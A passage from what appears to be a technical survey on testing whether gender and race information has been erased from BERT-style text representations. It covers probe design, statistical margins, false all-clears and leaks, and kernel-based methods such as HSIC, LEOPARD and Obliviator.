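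H_V(Z | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in V can reach with the vector, and H_V(Z) is the lowest that any can reach without it. If V contains every possible classifier, H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X) is ordinary mutual information. Mutual information includes information that a limited classifier cannot use. For example, an encrypted message may contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, but a reader without the key can use none of it.

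Linear guardedness, in the sense of *LEACE*, means that the usable information is zero when V consists of logistic regressions. The earlier example, with women at 0 and men at −1 and +1, meets this condition even though the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the full entropy of gender. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding holds much information in total but little that a given family can use.

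Processing a vector can never add mutual information, but it can make more of the existing information usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example. This is also why probes found more toxicity after Simai and colleagues undid the invertible map. A low score for usable information may therefore mean that the information is only hidden, and reports of the score should state the family V.

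Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to address the worry that a powerful probe may just memorise. In a typical control task, each word has a random label that stays the same in the training and test data, so a probe can predict the labels only by remembering which word has which. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

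Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, while a simpler one scores 92% and 60%. The simpler probe has higher selectivity, 32 points to 7, which makes it the better choice for learning what is easy to read from the representation. In a test of erasure, the tester should still report the 97% if the probe reached it on new words or people. If the same words or people appear in both the training and test data, the control is important because memorisation may account for most of the score. For biographies and tweets, the equivalent control is to shuffle labels by person.

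Pimentel and colleagues replace the control task with a control function, c, which discards part of the representation. They then measure how much information the full vector adds:

gain = I(Z; X) − I(Z; c(X)).

In their study, Z was a word's part of speech and c kept the word but not its context. BERT's vectors gave higher estimates than this control in only five of eleven languages. For gender, c could keep only the profession that a classifier predicts from the vector. The gain would then estimate how much gender information the vector holds beyond the predicted profession, which is useful when the encoder has to preserve profession. The gain can't replace the overall test, because an outside user can also exploit the association between gender and profession.

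### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) use minimum description length to measure both how well a probe predicts and how much effort it needs. In one version, a sender transmits the gender labels to a receiver who already has the vectors. The sender transmits the first block of labels at one bit each. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, where each label takes −log₂ p bits and p is the probability the probe gave that label. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new block. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns gender from few labels and predicts it well.

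In 2021, Mendelson and Belinkov used this measure on language-understanding models that had been trained with existing debiasing methods to ignore shortcuts in their datasets, such as telltale words. The shortcuts were easier to extract from the more strongly debiased models. These biases were not about gender, but a model debiased for gender may likewise rely on it less in its decisions while its representations make it easier to extract.

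Saillenfest and Lemberger report description length alongside accuracy for 100,000 biographies. FaRM is another earlier nonlinear method.

| Treatment of BERT's vectors | Gender accuracy | Description length | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.7 kilobits | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 15.7 kilobits | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 kilobits | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 kilobits | 51.4% |
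| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 192.2 kilobits | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 kilobits | 54.1% |

The first two rows show that LEACE hardly changed the MLPs' accuracy but made the description almost six times as long. The longer description means gender had become harder to extract, but nearly all of it was still there. Someone who looked only at description length might mistake this for partial removal.

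The other rows are puzzling. By accuracy, the 50-dimensional version of LEOPARD hides gender best of the four and FaRM worst, but by description length FaRM hides it best. Sending 100,000 binary labels never takes more than 100 kilobits, since the sender can transmit each one directly as a single bit. FaRM's figure is 2.4 bits per label, so on average the probes' predictions were much worse than a constant probability of one half. The likely cause is overfitting, which makes a probe confident about patterns that don't hold for new people. If so, the differences above 100 kilobits reflect how overconfident the probes were rather than how much gender information was left. It would be safer to treat all four as tied on this measure and compare them by their strongest probes.

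### Two protocols from 2026

Akbari et al. and Simai et al. both probe with much more than a single small MLP, and both report the highest accuracy they find. They use different sets of probes and handle repeated erasure runs differently.

| | Akbari and colleagues | Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main gender probes | Three runs of an MLP with two hidden layers; an RBF-kernel SVM with seven settings | Three runs of an MLP with five hidden layers |
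| Additional probes | A five-layer MLP; random forests with three depths | A four-layer MLP; an RBF-kernel SVM with seven settings; a nearest-neighbour classifier with two |
| Which erasure run they report | The worst of three | The best of five |

Every MLP with a reported width has 128 units per layer. Simai and colleagues chose theirs as the strongest in a search, and say that it is strictly stronger than the small one-layer MLP common in earlier work. This may be true on their data, but a deeper probe does not always recover more. When Akbari and colleagues tried a five-layer MLP and random forests on BERT encodings of biographies after erasure, these recovered less gender information than their standard ten runs. The ten runs are the better default for a headline figure because they cover two families of classifier. Adding a nearest-neighbour classifier would take little extra work,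 and it recovered the most information on two of Simai and colleagues' three datasets.

Neither paper specifies whether the experimenters chose the best probe using tuning data or test data. If they used test data, the reported leakage is slightly too high, which makes the eraser look worse than it is.

Choosing among erasure runs can have a larger effect. Simai and colleagues train each configuration with five random seeds, score each seed by its utility minus its leakage, and report the best one. This overstates the eraser's typical performance. If the score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five would be about 1.2 points above average. They apply the same rule to every method, so it distorts the comparison between methods less than the absolute figures. They also say their evaluation follows that of Akbari and colleagues, but Akbari and colleagues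 report the lowest trade-off curve from three runs (their main text says five).

Someone who will use the map can train five and keep the best, as long as they select it on tuning data and take the final figure from untouched test data. To judge a claim about the method in general, readers need all five results, or at least the average and the worst.

### Is 56.8% really above 53.7%?

For *Bias in Bios*, Simai and colleagues report results for the additional probes on BERT's erased vectors. They print the lowest gender accuracy in bold, but the highest is the relevant one for judging leakage.

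| Probe | Gender accuracy | Points above 53.7% | Test people needed to detect the excess | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF-kernel SVM | 54.30% | 0.60 | about 26,500 | 75.40% |
| Four-layer MLP | 55.63% | 1.93 | about 2,600 | 73.31% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.80% | 3.10 | about 1,000 | 74.80% |

The fourth column follows from the usual formula for sampling error. If a probe's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n people will be within

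1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p about 95% of the time. With p = 0.537, this margin is 2.2 points for 2,000 people and 0.3 points for 98,344. On the smaller test set, only the nearest-neighbour result would be clearly above the baseline, and one could put the other two down to chance. On the larger one, all three would be above it.

Simai and colleagues do not state how many biographies they tested. Their paper mentions 2,000 test examples, but these belong to a simulation with artificial data. It is much more likely that they used the 98,344 test biographies in Ravfogel and colleagues' split, which Akbari and colleagues used for frozen vectors. Simai and colleagues say that they follow Akbari and colleagues' protocol, and they describe a dataset with the same share of men. They may still have run an SVM or a nearest-neighbour search on a smaller sample to save time.

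The three rows also come from twelve attempts, counting restarts and settings. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by twelve, which raises the margin on 98,344 people to about 0.46 points. The MLP and the nearest-neighbour classifier remain far above it. The SVM's 0.60 exceeds it only narrowly, and would fall below it if the test set had 53.9% men instead of 53.7%. On 2,000 people, the corrected margin would be 3.2 points, and even the nearest-neighbour result would fall just short.

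If the test set was the large one, these vectors are not independent of gender. The leakage is 3.1 points, down from 45.7 before erasure, so the method hid most of what probes could use. The main five-layer MLP may have understated the leakage that remained. In an analysis of different settings, it reached 54.67% at the setting Simai and colleagues chose. If the table describes the same vectors, two of the three additional probes detected more leakage than the main one.

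The formula treats the baseline as a fixed number. A more exact comparison accounts for the probe and the constant guess being scored on the same people, so they differ only on those the probe labels female. If b of those people are women and c are men, the excess over the baseline is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of approximately √(b + c)/n. The margin of error is therefore smaller than the usual formula gives when the probe labels few people female.

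If a probe scores at the baseline of 53.7% on 2,000 people, its true accuracy could still be about 2 points higher. To support a claim that a particular probe's true accuracy is less than one point above the baseline, a tester needs about 9,600 people, and more if the measured accuracy is slightly above the baseline. These margins don't include the variation between erasure runs, which a tester can measure only by repeating the training.

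### Checklist

- Write down the claim before testing: which labels, which classifiers, and whether it covers the whole dataset or each profession.
- Freeze the encoder and the map, and save the vectors that users will receive. If the map is invertible, stop there, because it has removed nothing.
- Keep fitting, training, tuning and test data separate, with each person in only one set.
- Train fresh probes from at least three nonlinear families, with several sizes, settings and restarts.
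- Pick the strongest probe on the tuning data and run it once on the test data.
- Run the same battery on untouched vectors, linearly erased vectors, shuffled labels and a random projection of equal rank.
- Give the test set's size and its own majority baseline, with a margin of error that allows for the number of attempts.
- Report every erasure run, or the average and the worst, along with profession accuracy from the same runs.

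## Misleading results: false all-clears and false leaks

Even a careful protocol can give a wrong conclusion. In a false all-clear, every probe scores near the baseline although the vectors still contain gender information. In a false leak, a probe beats the baseline only because the vectors contain information correlated with gender, such as profession.

### Probes that failed although the information was there

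Akbari and colleagues' erasure method, Obliviator, alternates over many rounds between training an encoder and refining its output. To test whether the rounds were necessary, they tried to erase gender with a single encoder, an MLP with four hidden layers. MLP probes stayed at chance, but this was a false all-clear, since an RBF-kernel SVM reached about 80%. After a single refinement step reduced the number of dimensions, new MLP probes did as well as the SVM.

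The refinement step is a fixed function of the encoder's output, so it cannot have added gender information. The first MLPs must therefore have failed in training. If Akbari and colleagues had used only MLP probes, they would have reported complete erasure for vectors with about 26 points of leakage.

When a probe fails in this way, another type of probe may do much better, or the failing probe may give every input the majority label, so that its accuracy exactly equals the baseline and its training loss hardly changes. The remedy is to train other types of probe and to repeat the test after reducing the number of dimensions. Reduction can also discard gender information, so a probe's failure on the reduced vectors does not invalidate a success on the full ones.

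Gender can be hard to find if an encoder mixes men's and women's vectors finely without making them overlap. Akbari and colleagues warn that shuffling the vectors this way does not erase gender, because the shuffling may be reversible. Gender information is gone only when men's and women's vectors have the same distribution.

Suppose each representation is a single number between 0 and 1,000. Women's numbers lie between 0 and 1, between 2 and 3, and so on, and men's numbers lie in the gaps, so the number determines gender completely. An MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, produces a score made of at most 129 straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so the MLP can switch between "female" and "male" at most 129 times, but the pattern has 999 switches. No amount of training can raise its accuracy above 56.5%. A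 second hidden layer would allow far more switches, but they would be hard to learn, because with such a fine pattern a small change to the weights barely affects the loss.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is right more than 99% of the time with 100,000 training examples, but only about 62% of the time with 1,000, because the nearest example then often lies in a neighbouring interval.

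### Too few people, or the wrong scale

Real erased vectors can also look clean in a small sample. Simai and colleagues tested whether their erased tweet vectors still depended on race. They computed HSIC between the vectors and the race labels and checked whether it was larger than the values from shuffled labels. They repeated this test on 20 separate samples of each size. If there were no dependence, about one sample in 20 would still appear to show some by chance.

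| Tweets per sample | Samples showing dependence, DIAL-Mention | Samples showing dependence, DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Someone with only 1,000 tweets would have concluded that race was gone. For BERT's untouched vectors, 1,000 tweets were enough every time.

Testers can check whether a probe has too little training data by training it on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it. If its accuracy on new people is still rising with the full set, the final accuracy understates the leakage.

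Shrinking the vectors can also cause a false all-clear. An RBF kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between them. With γ = 10, two vectors at distance 1 have a similarity of about 0.00005. If an erasure map divides every vector by 100, the distance falls to 0.01 and the similarity rises to 0.999. An SVM with the same γ then treats all the vectors as nearly identical, even though multiplying them by 100 would restore the originals exactly. HSIC has the same weakness. Simai and colleagues prove that with a fixed Gaussian kernel it approaches zero as vectors shrink, even though the mutual information stays the same. To prevent their encoder from lowering HSIC just by shrinking the vectors, they rescale every vector to length one before computing it.

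A tester can rescale each dimension of the vectors to have variance 1 on the probe's training data, and run the probes with and without this step. The rescaling counts as part of the probe, so it gives the probe no information that an outside user would lack.

### What training accuracy and plots can show

Akbari and colleagues also measured a flexible probe's accuracy on its own training examples. The advantage of this check is that the probe doesn't have to generalize to new people. A probe trained on too few examples to learn the pattern may do badly on test data, but it has already been given the labels of its training examples.

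Low training accuracy could mean either that the gender information was erased or that the probe got stuck in training. One way to check the probe is to give each person an artificial label based on a known nonlinear rule, such as whether two of the numbers in their vector have the same sign, and see whether the probe can learn these labels.

High training accuracy doesn't prove leakage, because the probe may have memorised its training examples. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example always scores 100% on its training data. Even a linear classifier on 768 numbers can almost always separate 769 people, whatever their labels.

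Low training accuracy can be just as uninformative if the probe is small compared with the dataset. The five-layer MLP that Akbari and colleagues used has at most about 165,000 weights, while the usual training set for *Bias in Bios* has 255,710 people. The network may be unable to memorise that many labels even if no two vectors overlap. Accuracy near chance would then mean that the network found no pattern, not that the groups overlap. The shuffled-label control helps to distinguish these two explanations.

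Many papers support claims of erasure with plots made by t-SNE or UMAP, which place high-dimensional vectors on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. Akbari and colleagues refuse to use such plots as evidence because the plots often distort distances and show clusters as more or less separate than they are. Men's and women's points can therefore look mixed in a plot even if gender information remains in the vectors.

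A plot can fail to show gender information that a linear probe would find. Suppose each person is represented by a vector of 768 numbers. The first is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the other 767 are random, with variance 1 and no relation to gender. The squared distance between two people averages 1,534 if they have the same gender and 1,538 if they don't, but it varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 78. Gender has almost no effect on who is close to whom, so a plot based on neighbours would mix men and women thoroughly, even though a linear probe could classify everyone correctly using only the first number.

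### When profession gives gender away

A probe can also beat the baseline for reasons that have little to do with a gender signal. It may recognise individual authors, as Barrett and colleagues found with tweets. Keeping all of a person's texts in either the training set or the test set prevents this. Content that correlates with gender is harder to deal with because the erased vectors are often supposed to keep it.

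Suppose a dataset has two equally large professions, nursing, which is 90% women, and surgery, which is 10% women. The baseline accuracy for guessing gender is 50%, but guessing from profession is 90% accurate. An erasure map that kept profession perfectly and removed all other information about gender would therefore show 40 points of leakage.

This may have happened on a smaller scale in a figure in Akbari and colleagues' paper. It shows vectors of professors and physicians partway through erasure, when only three dimensions were left and could be plotted without t-SNE. Within each profession, men's and women's points look thoroughly mixed, and the caption describes gender as effectively erased. But at that stage a probe still identified gender with about 60% accuracy, against a baseline of 53.7%.

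Both observations could be right. Profession accuracy was about 85% at that stage, and Jourdan and colleagues report 62% accuracy for guessing gender from the true profession. If errors about profession were unrelated to gender, guessing the profession first and then the gender would be right about 60% of the time (0.85 × 62% + 0.15 × 50%), so profession alone could explain all the leakage. We can't tell from the plot whether it does, because two round clouds whose centres are half a standard deviation apart also allow about 60% accuracy, and few people would notice such a small shift in a scatter plot.

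Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) make the most detailed argument that probes produce false leaks, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They define a concept's features causally, so a number in the representation counts as a gender feature only if changing the gender in the text would change that number. By this definition, a probe that infers gender from profession has not found a gender feature.

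They tested this with a RoBERTa model that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. In the usual dataset for this task, contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so a model can learn to rely on negation. They trained the model only on pairs without such words, so it had no reason to use negation. They then trained a linear probe to detect negation from the model's representations. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, the probe scored about 50%. Its accuracy rose as the correlation grew, although the representations came from the same model.

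A linear probe's 50% accuracy is weak evidence that negation was absent, since a nonlinear probe might have found it. But the rise in accuracy on correlated data shows that the probe was using contradiction to predict negation. The uncorrelated dataset reveals this false leak. A tester with only correlated data would have mistaken the higher score for evidence that negation was present.

### Why probes use features they don't need

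Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use profession even if the gender features alone identify everyone correctly. Their proof covers linear classifiers that, like a linear SVM, maximise the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest points. Such a probe uses profession if profession also separates men from women among the points closest to the boundary of a gender-only classifier.

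In a small example, each person has two numbers, the first for profession (1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) and the second for gender (positive for men, negative for women). The four combinations of profession and gender are equally common, so profession doesn't predict gender overall.

| Group | Original vector | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeons | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
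| Male nurses | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female nurses | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A classifier that uses only the second number separates men from women perfectly, with a margin of 1. The points closest to its boundary are male surgeons and female nurses, and for these two groups profession also predicts gender. Giving both numbers equal weight therefore raises the margin to 1.41, the largest possible. A linear SVM maximizes the margin, so it chooses the direction (1, 1), which gives the profession number as much weight as the gender number.

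INLP then projects out this direction. Before the projection, a classifier that looked only at the first number recognised every surgeon and gave men and women the same score. Afterwards, it gives female surgeons a score of 2 and male surgeons a score of 0, so it now depends on gender. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo it. In this example, a second round would leave only zeros.

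Removing the difference of means would work here, since the group means are (0, 2) and (0, −2) and differ only in the gender number. But this depends on the four groups being the same size. If 90% of the men were surgeons and 90% of the women were nurses, the means would be (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, −1.2), and the removed direction would again have a large profession component.

### How much damage this does

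To measure the damage, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so using the concept could not help with the task. In one case, they used only women's tweets to train a classifier to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. Erasing gender should leave this classifier unchanged. They froze the classifier and its encoder, then ran about 20 rounds of INLP on datasets with different degrees of correlation between concept and task.

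On the sentence-pair data, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the two labels were correlated. On tweets, with gender or race as the concept, it dropped below 60%. Accuracy fell much less when the labels were uncorrelated, except on a synthetic dataset, where it fell to 50% in every case. Retraining the classifier after each round did not prevent the decline.

Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to drop can leave the classifier more dependent on the attribute being removed. The synthetic task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and sentences with number words were usually longer. When the number-word and length labels agreed in 80% of the sentences, task accuracy began to drop after a few rounds of INLP. At that point, changing only a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

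This is much worse than what Ravfogel and colleagues saw with biographies, where profession accuracy fell by only about seven points after INLP had removed 100 directions. One likely reason is that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders for tasks with only two answers. The information for such a task may lie along very few directions, and INLP can remove these quickly if its probes also use task information. The biographies cover 28 professions, and Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier within a single profession, so it couldn't use profession to predict gender. The experiments by Kumar and colleagues are therefore better evidence against running INLP on correlated data without such precautions than against projection in general.

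Adversarial training has a related problem. Kumar and colleagues prove, again for linear classifiers, that an encoder that keeps the concept can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that removes it, while giving the main classifier a larger margin. Training may then select the encoder that keeps the concept, and nobody could tell from the adversary's accuracy.

In their sentence-pair experiment, the main classifier still relied on negation after adversarial training, but the probe's accuracy alone could not show this. That accuracy never fell to 50%, and the level where it stopped rose with the correlation between negation and contradiction. The same would happen if the training had removed negation and the probe were predicting it from contradiction. They therefore measured the main classifier's accuracy on examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation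 words. Their spuriousness score compares this accuracy with that of a classifier trained without access to the concept. If the two accuracies were 60% and 80%, the score would be 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Adversarial training reduced the score but left it well above zero.

Probe accuracy can match what the correlated content predicts even when the attribute is still there. With the invertible map in Simai and colleagues' toxicity test, probes reached 71.3%, almost exactly the 71.4% achieved by guessing toxicity from a prompt's topic. Only topic seemed to be left, but inverting the map showed that much more had survived.

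### Probing within each profession

A tester can check whether gender leaks through anything other than profession by training and testing a separate probe within each profession. If everyone in the data is a nurse, knowing that someone is a nurse doesn't help the probe predict their gender. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea in their "clean probe", which they train only on examples with the same task label.

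In the two-profession example, the baseline within each profession is 90%. A probe that predicts the gender of new nurses with 94% accuracy must be using something other than profession. A probe with 90% accuracy may have found no gender signal, or one too weak to change which gender it predicts.

Suppose that, besides profession, the vectors contain a gender signal that is right 80% of the time in both professions. Among 1,000 nurses, it points to "male" for 80 of the 100 men but also for 180 of the 900 women. Even when the signal points to "male", "female" is the better guess. The probe therefore labels every nurse female and scores 90%, the same as it would without the signal.

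| What the vectors contain | Accuracy on everyone | Accuracy within professions | Accuracy within professions, genders weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither profession nor gender | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Profession only | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Profession and a gender signal that is 80% accurate | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Profession and a gender signal that is 95% accurate | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The usual practice of comparing accuracy with each profession's own baseline therefore turns a false leak into a false all-clear when a profession is very unbalanced. The last column avoids this by giving men and women equal weight within each profession, in both training and testing, which lowers the baseline to 50%. Another option is to report cross-entropy as well as accuracy. In the example, the 80% signal reduces the uncertainty about a nurse's gender from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, although accuracy stays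 the same.

Weighting women and men equally makes the result less precise, because it then depends heavily on the smaller group. With 900 women and 100 men, the margin of error is about 5 points. Pooling the weighted results from all professions narrows that margin, but the average can hide a large leak in one profession, so a tester should also check the largest professions separately.

Other content besides profession can correlate with gender. If the female surgeons in a dataset mostly operate on children and the male surgeons mostly on knees, a probe restricted to surgeons can still infer gender from the specialism. The tester could also split surgeons by specialism, and then by hospital or seniority, until each group is too small to test. Where to stop depends on what information the erased vectors are supposed to keep, which the tester has to decide before the test.

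### Does gender inferred from profession count as unremoved?

For privacy, gender information that can be inferred through profession still counts as a leak. If an organisation publishes vectors that let strangers infer people's gender with 90% accuracy, it doesn't matter to those people that the inference goes through their profession. The vectors therefore need to be independent of gender across the whole dataset, which is tested by comparing the overall probe's accuracy with the overall baseline.

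Meeting this standard can remove information that a classifier needs for its task. If the vectors in the two-profession example are independent of gender, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of women and men as nurses. In fact, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, so the classifier's error rates for the two genders add up to at least 80 points. With equally many women and men, it can identify at most 60% of professions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Simai and colleagues found a similar loss in a simulation in which the attribute depended on one of three hidden variables. As that dependence grew stronger, their method still kept probes for the attribute near chance, but it lost more of that variable while preserving the other two almost perfectly.

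The professions in *Bias in Bios* are much less segregated. If profession predicts gender with 62% accuracy, then by the same reasoning the highest possible profession accuracy under full independence is at least 84%, which is more than the roughly 80% that probes reach on BERT's original vectors. Consistent with this, Akbari and colleagues found that with vectors from a DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available during erasure, gender accuracy fell to the baseline while profession accuracy dropped only mildly. They conclude that the loss of accuracy seen with other models comes at least partly from how those models encode gender and profession, not only from a real-world link between the two.

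For fairness, the answer depends on the decision. A hospital hiring nurses needs to know who is a nurse, so erasing profession would make the system useless. If two equally qualified nurses receive the same score whatever their gender, neither is worse off because most nurses are women. The relevant test for the hospital is whether gender can be detected among people with the same profession. Kumar and colleagues similarly count an erasure as successful only if it leaves the features for the main task intact, even those that correlate with the concept.

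A lender is in a different position. Profession may help predict income, but a lender who already knows applicants' incomes and still marks down nurses is mostly marking down women. A probe run within each profession would miss this, because the unfairness is in how the lender treats one profession compared with another. Someone who releases vectors without knowing who will use them can't assume that profession is legitimate to reveal, and should report overall leakage as well as leakage within professions.

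## Erasing against nonlinear classifiers and testing independence directly

Someone who releases vectors publicly wants them to be independent of gender, but each probe tests only one classifier. The newest erasure methods therefore minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when the vectors and gender are independent. Testers can also compute HSIC on the finished vectors.

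### How HSIC measures dependence

LEACE makes every number in a vector uncorrelated with gender, but classifiers can still use squares, products and other functions of those numbers. HSIC covers a very large set of such functions at once. Akbari and colleagues explain HSIC through pairs of witness functions, a function f of the vector and a function g of the label, whose outputs vary together. For example, if f squares a number, it can show a difference in spread that the number itself does not. The kernel limits how sharply f can vary, because without a limit one could find a jagged f that fits any finite sample, even if vectors and labels were unrelated. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances over a full set of mutually perpendicular witness pairs.

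For n people, the usual estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K is an n × n table of the kernel similarity between each pair of vectors. L is the same kind of table for the labels, with 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts row and column averages (it is unrelated to the entropy H(Z)). The trace equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred tables, so HSIC is large when people with similar vectors tend to have the same gender.

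In a small example, eight people each have a single number as their representation, with four women at 0, two men at −1 and two men at +1. Under the kernel e^(−d²), similarity is 1 for two people at the same point, 0.368 at distance 1 and 0.018 at distance 2. Because the genders are balanced, each centred entry of L is ½ for a same-gender pair and −½ for a mixed one. The same-gender entries of K add up to 24.15 and the mixed ones to 11.77, so HSIC is ½ × (24.15 − 11.77) / 64, or 0.097. With a linear kernel, which multiplies the two numbers, HSIC is exactly 0 because both groups average 0.

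For a two-valued label, the formula reduces to

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² ‖m₁ − m₀‖²,

where p is the share of men and m₁ and m₀ are the average kernel features Φ(x) of men and women. HSIC is therefore zero exactly when the two averages are equal. This is the LEACE condition, applied to Φ(x) instead of x.

Equal average features imply independence only for some kernels. A linear kernel compares only the averages of the numbers themselves, and a polynomial kernel of degree 2 also compares the averages of their squares and products. In the earlier example, where men were at −1 and +1 and women followed a standard normal distribution, both groups had the same average x and x². Their average x⁴ differs (1 for men and 3 for women), but a degree-2 kernel misses this. The features of a Gaussian (RBF) kernel cover every power, so two different distributions never have the same average features. Statisticians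 call such kernels characteristic. If HSIC is zero under a characteristic kernel, men's and women's vectors have the same distribution, so the vectors are independent of gender.

K is too big to use with large datasets. With 16,384 people, it has 268 million entries. Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues therefore replace the kernel with between 1,500 and about 16,000 random wave-shaped functions whose products approximate it. This loses the guarantee, because for any finite list of functions, two different distributions can have the same averages. The loss seems to matter little here, since Simai and colleagues also trained with the exact kernel and got HSIC on held-out data that was indistinguishable from the approximation's.

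### From kSAL to LEOPARD

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced kSAL, which removes the directions in a kernel's feature space that covary most with the attribute. Classifiers that are nonlinear in that feature space may still predict the attribute, which is the same weakness Ravfogel and colleagues found in their own kernel method.

*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) introduces FaRM, which trains a neural network to maximise the number of bits needed to encode the vectors within each gender, spreading them out until they are uncorrelated. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduces KRaM, which extends this to attributes without fixed categories. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*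 (2026), KRaM pushes apart vectors with similar attribute values while keeping the total number of bits close to its original level.

FaRM can spread out each group as much as possible without making the groups alike, because its bit count depends only on averages of squares and products of the coordinates. Suppose the women's vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the men's are the four points halfway between them on the same circle. Both groups have the same values for these averages, and FaRM's objective is at its maximum, but the vector still determines gender.

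On frozen BERT vectors of biographies, Akbari and colleagues' probes still scored about 8 points above chance after the best of the earlier methods they tried. With fine-tuned BERT, the probes scored 14 points above chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger had found that probes scored only 3 points above the baseline after KRaM was applied to frozen vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger's implementation may have worked better, but they also used weaker probes.

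Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, compares the two distributions directly. It learns a matrix U with r perpendicular columns of length one and replaces each vector x with UUᵀx. Training minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is the average similarity between two men, plus that between two women, minus twice that between a man and a woman. The squared MMD equals ‖m₁ − m₀‖², so for binary gender it differs from HSIC only by the factor 2p²(1 − p)². Saillenfest and Lemberger sum five Gaussian kernels, with widths from an eighth of the typical distance between vectors to twice that distance, to catch fine and coarse differences.

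LEOPARD alone had trouble removing strong linear signals. At rank 10, gender accuracy was still 58.8%, and profession accuracy was 53.4%. The better results in the earlier table come from a version that first applies a LEACE-based projection.

Because LEOPARD is a projection, it can hide nonlinear information only by deleting the dimensions that carry it. In the earlier example, where ten numbers all varied more among men than among women, LEOPARD would have to delete all ten. A nonlinear map could keep the direction in which the ten numbers point and discard only their overall size, since men and women differ only in size. This may be why LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM on tweets. It left race accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%, while FaRM and KRaM both reached 53.7% and 73.9%.

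### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, can change the vectors nonlinearly. kSAL computes kernel features of the original vectors and erases gender from those features, whereas Obliviator searches for new vectors that don't reveal gender, even through their kernel features. No formula solves this problem, so Obliviator approaches a solution in rounds.

Write T for the encoder's output, Z for gender, X for the original vector, Xᵢ for the vector at the start of round i, and Y for profession. In each round, Obliviator takes these steps:

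1. Train a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to minimise HSIC(T, Z) − τ₁ HSIC(T, X) − τ₂ HSIC(T, Xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(T, Y).
2. Compute kernel features of the output T and find all combinations of them that are uncorrelated with gender.
3. Among these, keep the combinations that covary most with X, Xᵢ and, if available, Y. Their values form the vector for the next round.

Step 2 is a null-space projection in the kernel's feature space. The weights τ control how strongly the training objective rewards keeping other information. The supervised variant uses profession labels Y, while the unsupervised one omits the terms with Y.

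Akbari and colleagues include X and Xᵢ even when profession labels are available, because HSIC adds strong and weak dependences into one number, so training can lower the loss by giving up the weak ones. Information about profession that is only weakly related to the labels may be more prominent in X or Xᵢ, which would make it more likely to survive.

The rounds are necessary because the goals conflict. When Akbari and colleagues trained one network to do everything at once, gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender reached chance. Even with rounds, the last part of the erasure is the slowest. On frozen BERT vectors without profession labels, gender accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds, but going from 60% to chance took 324 of the 483 seconds. With fine-tuned BERT, the last step, from 63% to chance, took 97% of the time. A developer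 who stops when progress slows may therefore leave gender accuracy well above chance.

### A conditional autoencoder

HSIC is less suited to measuring what an eraser keeps, because rescaling the vectors changes HSIC without changing the information they carry. Simai and colleagues use this to prove that two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC but different mutual information. Maximising HSIC(T, X) therefore favours whatever the kernel weights heavily. Obliviator reduces the problem by normalising its vectors, but Simai and colleagues think this does not solve it in general.

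Their own method uses HSIC only to remove gender and measures what it keeps by reconstruction. An encoder e turns the 768 numbers from BERT into a vector T of 512 numbers. A decoder d receives T together with the person's gender label and tries to rebuild the original vector. Both train together to minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ), zᵢ)‖² + λ HSIC(T, Z).

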